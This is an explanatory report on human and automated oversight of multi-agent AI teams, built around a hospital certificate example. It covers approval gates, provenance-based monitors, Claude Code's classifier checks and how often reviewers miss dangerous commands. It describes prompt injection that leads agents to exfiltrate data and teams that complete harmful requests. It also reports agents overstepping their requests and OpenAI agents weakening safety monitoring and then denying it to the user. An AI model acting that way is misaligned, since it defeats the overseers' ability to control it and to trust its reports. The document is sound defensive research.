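In 105 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the user's review contributed to the problem. Of these, 80 involved a user who had set the software to approve actions automatically, and 31 involved a request that did not say enough for an informed decision. At least six reports had both problems. Zhong and colleagues link the two problems because a user who faces hundreds of requests in a session, many of them uninformative, has a strong reason to stop reading them. The reports describe only cases in which something went wrong or a weakness came to light, so they can't show how often review prevents harm.

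The uninformative requests typically showed a command but not its effects. A short, familiar command can start a script that does almost anything, and a person who approves the command also approves the script. A request that shows only "run the deployment script on server 1" would give the hospital's administrator little to judge. A better request would include the certificate file's name and expiry date, the settings that will change, whether the site will go down, and whether a backup exists.

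AWS also wants reviewers to see the agent's reasoning, its sources and the possible consequences, with the main points first, so that they don't have to search through raw logs. In a star, those details are spread across several workers. The deploying worker has the proposed command, the reading worker has the number of servers, and the writing worker has the configuration changes. The request has to combine these details, and if the manager combines them, the request may contain the manager's mistakes.

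### When permitted actions add up to a forbidden result

A request for approval can describe an action accurately but omit what makes it dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Instructions planted in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying the full invoice data into a file and asking to send it to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

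The problem is harder when different workers take the steps. Suppose the administrator has said that private keys must never leave the hospital's servers:

1. The reading worker copies a server's settings, including its private key, to the shared folder.
2. The writing worker compresses the folder into a file called "support report".
3. The deploying worker asks to send the support report to the certificate's issuer, an approved contact.

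No worker breaks a rule before the last step, and the deploying worker may not know what the file contains. The manager has only the workers' reports, which may not mention the key. An approval gate on the deploying worker's tool would show the administrator a harmless-looking file and a trusted recipient.

Hossain and colleagues therefore base the request on a record of what the tools did, and not on the agent's own account. The software tracks where each file came from. If it creates a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to z_k, the recorded ancestry L of the new file includes that of every input:

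L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(z_k)

The support report would count the private key among its ancestors even if the worker that wrote it had left the key out. That may cause a false alarm, but sensitive origins can't disappear from the record unnoticed. Before an important action, a monitor compares the action's combined effect with the user's rules and classifies it as allowed, a violation, or unknown if part of the history is missing.

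The request then shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action, and one sentence on its combined effect, with links to the recorded events behind it. At the hospital, that sentence might be "This file was made from a folder that contained the private key of server 1, and it would go to the certificate's issuer." The sentence doesn't describe the action as a violation, so the administrator still has to compare the action with the restriction. The approval applies only to the settings that the person reviewed. If a setting is just a file name, the developer would also need to record the file's contents, because another worker could change the file after the approval.

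Hossain and colleagues tested this design with 80 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each. Half of the actions they reviewed were unsafe. Each person used one of four kinds of request:

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact settings | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
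| Also the user's rules and a log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The effect of organising it around the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, it lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, each of the detailed requests led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30. That group is small, but it most resembles a star in which several workers handle a file, and a single sentence may not be enough in such cases. Hossain and colleagues suggest showing the chain step by step or as a diagram.

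The monitor also worked without a person. In 240 test runs with malicious content, agents carried out 110 forbidden actions when nothing stopped them and 13 when the software blocked everything the monitor classed as a violation or unknown. Completed harmless jobs fell only from 214 to 206 out of 240. Both agents ran on small models with 8 billion parameters, so the rate of forbidden actions is weak evidence about stronger models.

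In a separate test, the monitor missed more violations when its record was incomplete. It detected 86% of the violations that arose from a combination of steps, but 60% when it could not link files to their sources and 64% when some events were missing. When events were missing and the monitor blocked unknown cases, only 77% of harmless jobs finished. In a star, the record would have to cover every worker's tools and the shared folder. If it left out the hospital's reading worker, the monitor could not trace the support report back to the private key.

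Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to the administrator and stating what evidence is missing. The administrator could then open the support report before deciding, or ask the manager to regenerate it from files the software has recorded.

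## What is lost between the human and the workers

In a star, the manager rewrites the person's request before any worker acts on it, and it rewrites the workers' reports before the person reads them. This can weaken oversight, because a worker may carry out a task the person never requested, and the person may accept a result without learning what the team did to get it.

### Going down: how a task gains authority

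A worker usually sees its assignment but not the conversation between the person and the manager. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* documents the workers in Claude Code, the company's tool for programming with agents. Besides the assignment, these workers get general instructions for their role and, in most cases, the project's standing instruction files. If the assignment is unclear, a worker can't ask the user about it, because Claude Code removes the tool for doing so from every worker.

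A worker treats the manager's message much like a message from the person. Under Anthropic's published guidelines for its Claude models, a manager acts as its workers' user or operator (the company or developer that deploys a model). A worker's report counts only as information, and the manager doesn't have to follow any instructions in it. Treating the manager as a user or operator lets it run a team without proving where every assignment came from, but also gives its own ideas the same authority as the person's request.

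Suppose it is 11 a.m. at the hospital. The administrator told the manager earlier that the booking site must stay up during clinic hours, and the deploying worker has just installed the new certificate on one server. Three messages follow:

| From | To | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Manager | "The site still shows the old certificate. Fix the certificate." |
| Deploying worker | Manager | "The server has the new certificate but won't use it until it restarts." |
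| Manager | Deploying worker | "Restart the server." |

Each message is a reasonable response to the one before. But the restart takes the site down while patients are booking, which the administrator had ruled out. The deploying worker can't detect the violation because the manager never passed on the rule about clinic hours, and the instruction comes from the agent that the worker treats as its user.

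An agent can overreach like this without any workers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives an example in which a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. With a single agent, a checker can compare the user's words with the agent's action because both are in the same record, but delegation puts them in separate records. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases, which OpenAI disclosed in October, in which a manager and its worker took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One of the managers then wrongly denied it to the user.

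### Anthropic's checks at delegation and on return

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (a separate model that allows or blocks actions) replaces a person's approval of each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), this is the standard setting on individual and team plans. The classifier judges an action by comparing it with the user's messages. That comparison fails inside a worker, because the manager's instruction appears where the user's message would be. If the classifier looked only at the hospital's deploying worker, it would mistake the manager's request for a restart for the user's.

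Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier at the moment of delegation, when the instruction is still recognisable as the manager's own choice. If the classifier refuses, the worker never receives the task, and the manager gets the reason. Under the classifier's instructions, the user's request sets what the agent may do, and anything the agent chooses by itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

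Under that rule, "fix the certificate" doesn't cover restarting a live server in the middle of the day, so the check should stop the manager's third message. The manager could then ask the administrator, or wait until the clinic closes. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. It can make the same mistake in the hospital's case, because a restart is a normal part of replacing a certificate. A specific assignment helps because the classifier can compare the action it names with what the administrator wrote.

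The check on return is meant to catch workers that start with a legitimate task and go wrong later, for example because a web page or file contains malicious instructions. Before the manager receives the report, the classifier reviews everything the worker did and, according to Anthropic's current documentation, the text of the report. If the classifier finds a problem, the software places a security warning above the report and delivers both.

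Anthropic doesn't explain why this check only warns, but there are several possible reasons. The check runs after the worker has acted, so withholding the report would undo nothing. The worker's actions also went through the same approval process before they ran. Discarding the report would lose any sound findings in it, and after a false alarm the team would have to repeat the whole subtask. The manager may also need the report to repair any damage. If the hospital's deploying worker had changed the wrong server, the manager would have to know which one.

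The warning goes to the manager, so the administrator learns of it only if the manager mentions it. In the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, agents often had evidence of an error and did nothing about it. A developer at the hospital could have the software copy each warning to the administrator.

Claude Code also guards against false claims of permission in a report. Each report returned as a worker's result has a header stating that approval claims inside it carry no authority from the user. If the deploying worker writes "the administrator has approved the restart", the manager shouldn't treat that as approval. The header is only text for the manager to interpret, but any action the manager then takes must still pass the usual permission checks.

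Real approvals can apply more widely than the person intended. Claude Code, like OpenAI's tools, passes a worker's request for permission straight to the person. But if the person gives a background worker an answer that lasts beyond that one action, the software applies it to the whole session, including the manager. An administrator who let the deploying worker restart test servers for the rest of the day would also give the manager that permission.

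Anthropic tested auto mode's approval process as a whole and published no separate results for the two handover checks. Its figures therefore don't show how often the check at delegation catches a task that nobody requested, or how often a manager responds properly to a warning.

### Going up: what the summary leaves out

The person normally reads the manager's summary, which the manager writes from the workers' own summaries. Suppose the manager's restart instruction went through, and the hospital's team then finished the job. The table follows four events from the deploying worker's record to the administrator:

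| What the worker did | What its report says | What the manager's summary says |
|---|---|---|
| Installed the certificate on both servers | "Installed on both servers" | "The new certificate is on both servers" |
| Restarted one server, which took the site down for three minutes | "Restarted the first server" | Nothing |
| Gave more accounts access to the private key so that the second server could read it | Nothing | Nothing |
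| Loaded the site from inside the hospital's network | "Checked that the site loads" | "The site is working" |

The manager was not trying to deceive the administrator. It had no information about the private key. It left out the restart because the administrator had asked about the certificate, and the restart was only a step towards it. It had no reason to doubt that the site was working, although nobody had tested access from outside the network, where patients connect. A summary that answers the question asked tends to omit side effects, which a supervisor most needs to know about.

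A test of the manager's honesty could easily miss this. Someone who compared the summary with the worker's report would find one omission and no false statement. The access to the private key appears in neither text, so they could discover it only from the worker's record or the server.

Reports of side effects, like findings, can get lost at each extra layer of agents. Claude Code lets workers start their own workers, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. If each agent passed on 80% of the side effects it knew about, the person would hear about 64% of those from the first layer and 41% of those from the third. More should reach the person if the manager explicitly asks workers to report side effects.

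The administrator can ask the manager for more detail, but the manager may have only the reports it received. It is better to have the manager ask the worker, which usually still has its full history. Asking "What did you change apart from the certificate?" might well reveal the access to the private key, though the answer would still be the worker's own account of its work.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners who use agents and a survey of another 115. The practitioners understood their agents mainly through what they could observe and review, such as outputs, changes, logs and reasoning traces. They were less sure about the agents' decisions, use of data and other activity behind the scenes. The study didn't compare teams of agents with single agents, so it can't show how a manager affects this uncertainty. But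 a star probably makes it worse, because more of the work happens out of the person's view.

### Reading the workers' records

Direct access to the workers' records lets a person check the summary against what happened. The hospital's administrator could see the exact commands, the failed attempts, the time of the restart and the change in access to the private key. If something went wrong, the administrator could also see whether the manager gave a bad instruction or the worker departed from a good one.

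In Claude Code, a user can open a worker's transcript from a list of tasks. A background worker that finishes successfully stays on that list for only 30 seconds, although a transcript that is already open stays open. This suits someone watching the work, but an administrator who reads the summary an hour later needs saved records that are easy to find.

If the hospital's three workers make 40 tool calls each and the administrator spends 15 seconds reading each call, a full review takes 30 minutes, which could be longer than doing the certificate job by hand.

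Anthropic warns that sending the details through the manager could use up much of its context, so the person should be able to read the records without the manager having to read them first.

A quicker option is to have software go through the tool calls and list every action that changed something. If eight of the 120 calls changed something, the administrator could check them in two minutes. The list would include the private key, even though both agents left it out, because no agent decides what goes on the list. Hossain and colleagues' approval requests rely on recorded events for the same reason. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend making consequential actions and access to resources easier to review.

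Such a list wouldn't show that a worker had read something it shouldn't have, unless the software also recorded access to sensitive files. It also wouldn't show work that the team failed to do, such as updating a third server. Some claims are quicker to check directly than through any log. For example, the administrator can open the booking site on a phone outside the hospital's network and look at the certificate's expiry date.

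### Whether a divided team refuses harmful requests

The hospital's administrator is honest, and the risk is that the team does more than they asked. The workers' narrow view also matters when the request itself is harmful. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, gave harmful requests to a single agent and to teams with different arrangements. They used 100 requests for a web browser, 160 for writing code and 44 for controlling a desktop computer. Language models graded the results, and two researchers checked the cases in which the grading looked doubtful. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the systems completed the following shares of the harmful requests:

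| Arrangement | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Manager with one worker | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Star with four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

On the browser tasks, the star with four specialists completed three times as many harmful requests as the single agent and was the riskiest arrangement. On the code and desktop tasks, however, it was the safest of the three topologies with four specialists. The manager with one worker completed five harmful browser requests and the single agent ten, a difference that could be due to chance. On the desktop tasks, the star, the mesh and the chain completed four, six and seven requests, so their ranking is uncertain.

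On the browser tasks, the single agent refused 75% of the harmful requests before starting work. In the star with four specialists, 45% were refused before work started, and only another 2% were refused by a worker. Hagag and colleagues attribute the difference to a gap in responsibility, in which the manager divided the work without judging whether it was safe and each worker received an instruction that revealed little about the whole task. They suggest that the mesh did better on these tasks because each of its agents could see the goal.

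Workers caught much more on the code tasks. Refusals before delegation fell from 84% with the single agent to 26% in the star, but workers refused another 32%. A piece of harmful code may be easier to recognise out of context than a single step in a browser.

A developer who tested only harmless browser tasks would not have noticed the problem, because the star with four specialists succeeded 97.6% of the time on them and the single agent 92.9%.

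The choice of model mattered more than the arrangement. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser requests in any arrangement, and none of the code requests in any star. Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, completed 9% of the browser requests as a single agent and 37% in the star with four specialists. GPT-5.4 completed more of the desktop requests, with 11.4% as a single agent, 15.9% as a manager with one worker and 6.8% in the star with four specialists. These percentages correspond to five, seven and three requests, which are enough to show that a strong model doesn't refuse everything but too few to tell much about which arrangement is best.

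The experiment had no human review or monitors, so its figures describe teams that nothing outside the agents could stop. Requiring the user's approval wouldn't have helped much, because the user in these tests wanted the harm. A second person or an automated monitor might have blocked some of the requests, ideally after comparing the original request with the team's combined work.

### What developers can change

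One response is to give each worker the person's original request, word for word, along with the manager's assignment. The hospital's deploying worker would then read "keep the site up during clinic hours" next to "restart the server" and could notice the conflict. Claude Code does something similar in two ways. Most workers load the project's standing instruction files directly, so a rule the administrator writes there reaches them even if the manager doesn't repeat it. The software can also create a "fork", a worker that inherits the whole conversation. But a fork also receives the same tools as the agent that started it, so the developer gives up tighter permissions to gain that context.

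The closest test of this idea is Hagag and colleagues' experiment with shared memory, in which every agent could see the full history of actions, observations and reasoning. Sharing memory did not reliably help. In the star with four specialists running on GPT-4o, harmful completion rose from 31% to 33% on the browser tasks and from 17.5% to 23.8% on the code tasks, and stayed at 9.1% on the desktop tasks. For GPT-5.4 on the browser tasks, it fell from 3% to 1%. More context can help a worker recognise harm, but it can also make a harmful task easier to complete if the worker doesn't recognise the harm.

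That experiment shared far more than the original request and tested deliberate misuse, so it doesn't show whether a short copy of an honest administrator's words would help a worker question an unrequested restart. Anthropic's work on its classifier gives some indirect evidence that it would. A version that read only the agent's tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Evidently, seeing the user's words helped the classifier recognise what was authorised.

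Another response is to give each worker only the permissions that its job requires. In Claude Code, workers inherit most of the manager's tools unless the developer lists the tools they may use or the ones they may not. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives the example of a research worker that can only read and an implementation worker that can edit. In auto mode, workers run under the same approval rules as the manager even if the developer sets a different mode for them, so the restriction has to be in the tools. For the hospital, a developer might set these limits:

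| Worker | May do without asking | Needs the administrator's approval | Has no access to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Read the configuration on the listed servers | Nothing | Private keys, tools that make changes |
| Writing | Save drafts in one folder | Nothing | Live servers |
| Deploying | Check which certificate a server is using | Installing a certificate, restarting a server | Other servers, cancelling a certificate |

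With these limits, "restart the server" would lead to a request that the administrator sees, whatever the manager had written. But permissions can't show what the person wants. The deploying worker's access to the restart tool doesn't mean the administrator has asked for a restart today. Salerno and colleagues advise designers to keep what an agent may do separate from what the user intended.

Restricting each worker also doesn't restrict what the team can do together. In Hagag and colleagues' experiment, the specialists had narrower tool access than the single agent, yet they completed more of the harmful requests on the browser tasks than the single agent did. The specialists' roles and tools changed together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of narrower access. Limiting permissions is a sound way to contain one misled worker, but the combined result still needs to be checked.

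Workers could also question or refuse an assignment. The refusals on the code tasks show that workers sometimes do this unprompted, but Hagag and colleagues did not compare workers invited to object with workers that weren't, or test whether a worker that could ask questions would catch more. A refusal also has limited effect if it goes only to the manager, which can give the task to another worker.

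An objection about authority should therefore go to the person. The hospital's developer could give the deploying worker a tool that sends a question straight to the administrator, such as "The manager has told me to restart the server now, which would take the booking site down for about three minutes. Did you ask for this?" The developer would have to limit the tool to actions that are hard to undo or that affect patients, because three workers asking about every step would soon interrupt the administrator more than the manager did.

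## How well people review agents' actions

An approval gate protects the hospital only if the administrator rejects harmful actions. Anthropic published a large test of whether people do this in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Most reviewers in the test approved a clearly dangerous command.

### One dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's decision. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

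Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, so the miss rate, the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer lets through, was 86.4%. The margin of error was about two percentage points. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests.

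The decline fits approval fatigue, in which a reviewer pays less attention as requests accumulate. But fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because about 83% of testers approved the command early in a session. Some may not have read it, and others may have read it without recognising the danger, but the study doesn't separate these explanations. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the command was random. If it wasn't, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to approve from the start.

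The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so a destructive command in the test environment threatened none of their files. A hospital administrator who would have to explain an outage has more reason to read carefully. However, some evidence suggests that people also approve harmful actions on real projects. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This figure covers only flagged sessions, and a model graded the harm, so it doesn't measure how often reviewers miss harmful actions.

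Anthropic also sells the alternative to manual review, so it had a commercial reason to publish this comparison. Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that auto mode resists attacks. How much programming experience the participants had is also unclear, because Anthropic calls them professional testers in its article but paid developers in the chart caption that Willison quotes.

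The study tested only whether people notice a command whose danger is clear from its text. Many of the administrator's decisions depend on facts that don't appear in any command, such as whether the clinic is open. This is partly why Wang, Li and Tian consider human participation indispensable. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves out the user's circumstances and tolerance for risk, and even a perfect model can't recover information that nobody gave it. The three researchers agree that approval currently works badly, and describe its users as "OK-button machines". Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would include installing a certificate on the hospital's live servers.

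### What an approval rate can show

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks a rate this high suggests that many users click by reflex. The rate can't establish this by itself. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests at the hospital are dangerous, and two administrators review them:

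| Administrator | Dangerous requests refused (of 10) | Harmless requests refused (of 990) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Careless | 0 | 30 | 97% |

The careful administrator has a miss rate of 0% and the careless one has a miss rate of 100%, but their approval rates are the same. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

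The 97% also excludes every action for which users had turned permission requests off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. Anthropic had earlier reported an approval rate of 93%, which Salerno and colleagues cite. The rate could have risen because people are paying less attention, agents are proposing fewer bad actions, or different requests now reach the user.

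Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions, so they evidently don't approve everything by reflex. But the rejection rate doesn't measure how many faulty plans they catch, because people may reject a plan for reasons that have little to do with safety. For example, the hospital's administrator might reject a plan because they want the deployment moved to the evening, and still miss the second server.

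The hospital would learn more from other measurements. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject an action, and checking the quality of a sample of their decisions. It also describes testing reviewers with planted requests that contain a significant but harmless error, which the software blocks before they can take effect. The hospital could occasionally ask its administrator to approve an installation on a server that doesn't exist. If the administrator approves most of these requests, the deploying worker is in practice more autonomous than specified in the hospital's policy.

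### What reviewers say they do

Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee said that reviewing defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

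About 77% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Yet few of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The two groups and their tasks differed, which may explain part of the gap, but people probably also overestimate how carefully they read.

Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or deadlines, so software shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. If the hospital's software used the administrator's past approvals to decide which requests to stop showing, it might permanently hide requests that the administrator had approved during a week of inattention.

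*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that people who check an agent's work carefully don't necessarily check its actions. Overall, 64% of respondents said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The hospital's administrator might likewise read every line of the writing worker's draft and then approve the deploying worker's requests with little review.

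Developers who knew about the dangers didn't report being more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types of action. The data are self-reported by volunteers, and the survey can't show what caused the pattern, but it gives little reason to expect that warning the hospital's reviewers about risks would make them more careful.

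Experienced users also supervise differently. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code interrupt it in 5% of turns and more experienced ones in around 9%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the software approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and the share grows with experience. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy: people stop approving each action (being in the loop) and step in when they need to (being on the loop). The Decoder is more sceptical because experienced users don't intervene much more often.

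Neither figure measures whether people interrupted in time or for the right reason. If the hospital's deploying worker can restart a server in a few seconds, an administrator watching it may not have time to react before the booking site goes down.

### Experiments by other researchers

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied people who don't work in software as they supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, a trip and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time. They each spent about 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or just under 8 seconds per decision.

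Approving an extra action isn't always a mistake. For example, 88% of these participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many users might welcome. But 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 35% let it read private messages.

Another 44 participants saw only ten requests, because a model had already allowed eight actions that the task required. Seven of the ten were for the same overreaching actions, and participants approved 46.1% of those. Reviewing fewer requests didn't make people noticeably more careful, but 18 requests may be too few to cause much fatigue.

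*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how well 36 programmers check an agent's finished work. Each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code had a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks, in two it had a defect that made the checks fail, and in two it was correct. The programmers fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The hospital administrator's stated confidence in a deployment is therefore weak evidence that they checked it well.

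Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed one. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents had no clear effect.

A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task with failed checks, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but if the pattern holds, an administrator who has just caught a bad request may soon go back to approving quickly.

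The table puts these results next to Anthropic's and to the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which volunteers used four kinds of request:

| Experiment | Reviewers | Bad items in each session | Bad items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 24% to 55%, depending on the request |
| Yan, with every action held | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 40% |
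| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | 2 of 6 hidden, 2 of 6 visible | 61% of the hidden ones |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1, among routine requests | 86% |

People generally missed a larger share of bad items when those items were rarer. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity was the cause, but older research is consistent with that explanation. Dissanayake and colleagues summarise decades of studies in which people monitored automation less closely when it was reliable. Wang, Li and Tian compare this to web browsers, whose users clicked through more than 90% of some security warnings without reading them. In a hospital, dangerous requests would probably be rarer than in any of these experiments, so reviewers could miss an even larger share of them, though real consequences might partly offset this.

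### How much one reviewer can handle

The time needed for review grows with the team. If w workers each take a actions an hour, the gate holds a share h of them and each decision takes t seconds, the review time needed in every hour is

w × a × h × t ÷ 3,600 hours

If ten worker agents each take 60 actions an hour and 10% are held for approval, they produce 60 requests an hour. At 30 seconds per request, one person spends half of every hour reviewing them. A hundred agents produce 600 requests an hour, which would take five people reviewing full-time. Five is optimistic, because it leaves no time for breaks, hard cases or requests that arrive together.

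At 60 requests an hour, each extra second per decision adds a minute to the hourly workload. At the median times Hossain and colleagues measured, a reviewer would spend about 16 minutes of every hour on decisions if requests had a short description, and about 33 minutes if they were organised around the action's consequence.

The number of requests matters as well as the time. A reviewer of ten workers would reach the fiftieth request within the first hour, and each of the five reviewers of a hundred workers would reach it in 25 minutes. After their fiftieth request, Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands. The hospital's certificate job from the earlier example is much smaller. Its workers made 120 tool calls, eight of which changed something. Approving those eight would take the administrator four minutes, and approving all 120 would take an hour.

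Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how holding more actions could make a system less safe. The simulated reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of requests reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. Up to C, the reviewer catches everything. Each further request lowers the probability by two percentage points until it reaches 20%. With C = 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

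Turan applied this formula to 125 actions by coding agents. Fixed rules had scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model had scored the rest. The gate holds every action above a chosen score and lets the rest run. A dangerous action can therefore get through because its score was too low or because the reviewer was tired. For three capacities, the simulation gave these results:

| Capacity (C) | Share of actions held at the safest setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through when every action is held |
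|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With C = 25, holding every action for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while holding 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Holding fewer actions lets some dangerous ones through unreviewed, but it keeps the reviewer alert for more of the others.

Turan, the sole author, assumed the fatigue curve in this simulation and acknowledges that the assumption largely produces the finding that holding fewer actions is safer. The simulated reviewer never makes a mistake while fresh, whereas most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early on. The simulated reviewer also never recovers after a break. About two thirds of the 125 actions counted as dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. The simulation can illustrate the trade-off, but the hospital couldn't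 use it to decide what share of actions to hold.

The same formula suggests that sharing the work could help. If C is 25 and the dangerous actions are spread evenly among 125 requests, one reviewer misses about half of them. Two reviewers who each take half of the requests miss less than a quarter.

A hospital that wants to hold fewer actions also has to decide which ones are risky. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions from the viewpoint of three imaginary reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one focused on compliance. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. The three were designed to have different attitudes, so the kappa doesn't show how much real administrators would disagree.

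### What makes review better

Giving reviewers clearer evidence about an action has the best experimental support. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people given the fullest and best organised request approved less than half as many unsafe actions as those given a short description. They also answered 82% of questions about the action correctly, compared with 57%, but rated their workload higher, at 43 out of 100 compared with 27. The volunteers knew they were there to review, so the result may not hold for someone who is busy with other work. Wu and colleagues' survey offers weaker support. Developers who inspect the exact changes to their code reported approving four types of risky action more carefully, but they may be more careful people in general.

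The evidence moderately supports sending fewer requests. Anthropic's figures and the practitioners' accounts both suggest that attention declines with repetition. But refusals were rare even early in Anthropic's sessions, and Yan's participants were no more careful with ten requests than with 18. The more certain benefit is that reviewers can spend more time on each request. If the hospital's administrator has only eight requests, they can spend two minutes on each and finish in 16 minutes.

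People can also avoid approval requests by setting rules in advance, but only if the rules allow or forbid an action outright. In Yan's experiment, 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions that the software prompted them about. Overall, 60% of overreaching actions went ahead, compared with 40% when people decided on every action, although participants felt equally in control. The "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions without relying on anyone's attention, but they also blocked 11 actions that the task required. The hospital could sensibly use "never" for cancelling a certificate, since replacing the old one doesn't require it.

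Reviewing plans is promising but less well tested. Users push back on plans far more often than on single actions, but Anthropic didn't measure how many faulty plans they accept. Approving a plan may reduce the number of later decisions, though the administrator would still have to approve the installation itself.

Feedback on missed errors may help too, though the evidence is weak. Dissanayake and colleagues showed programmers the results of their first three tasks before they began the other three. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, but practice with the tasks could also have caused this. Their confidence hardly changed. Whenever the administrator approves a planted request, the hospital could tell them soon afterwards and explain what in the request should have made them refuse it.

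## Automated checks in front of the human

A classifier can handle routine approvals, so that a person decides only the cases it doesn't settle. Claude Code's auto mode is the best documented example. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it in March 2026 as a research preview for the Team plan, and described it as a middle path between asking about every action and asking about none. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

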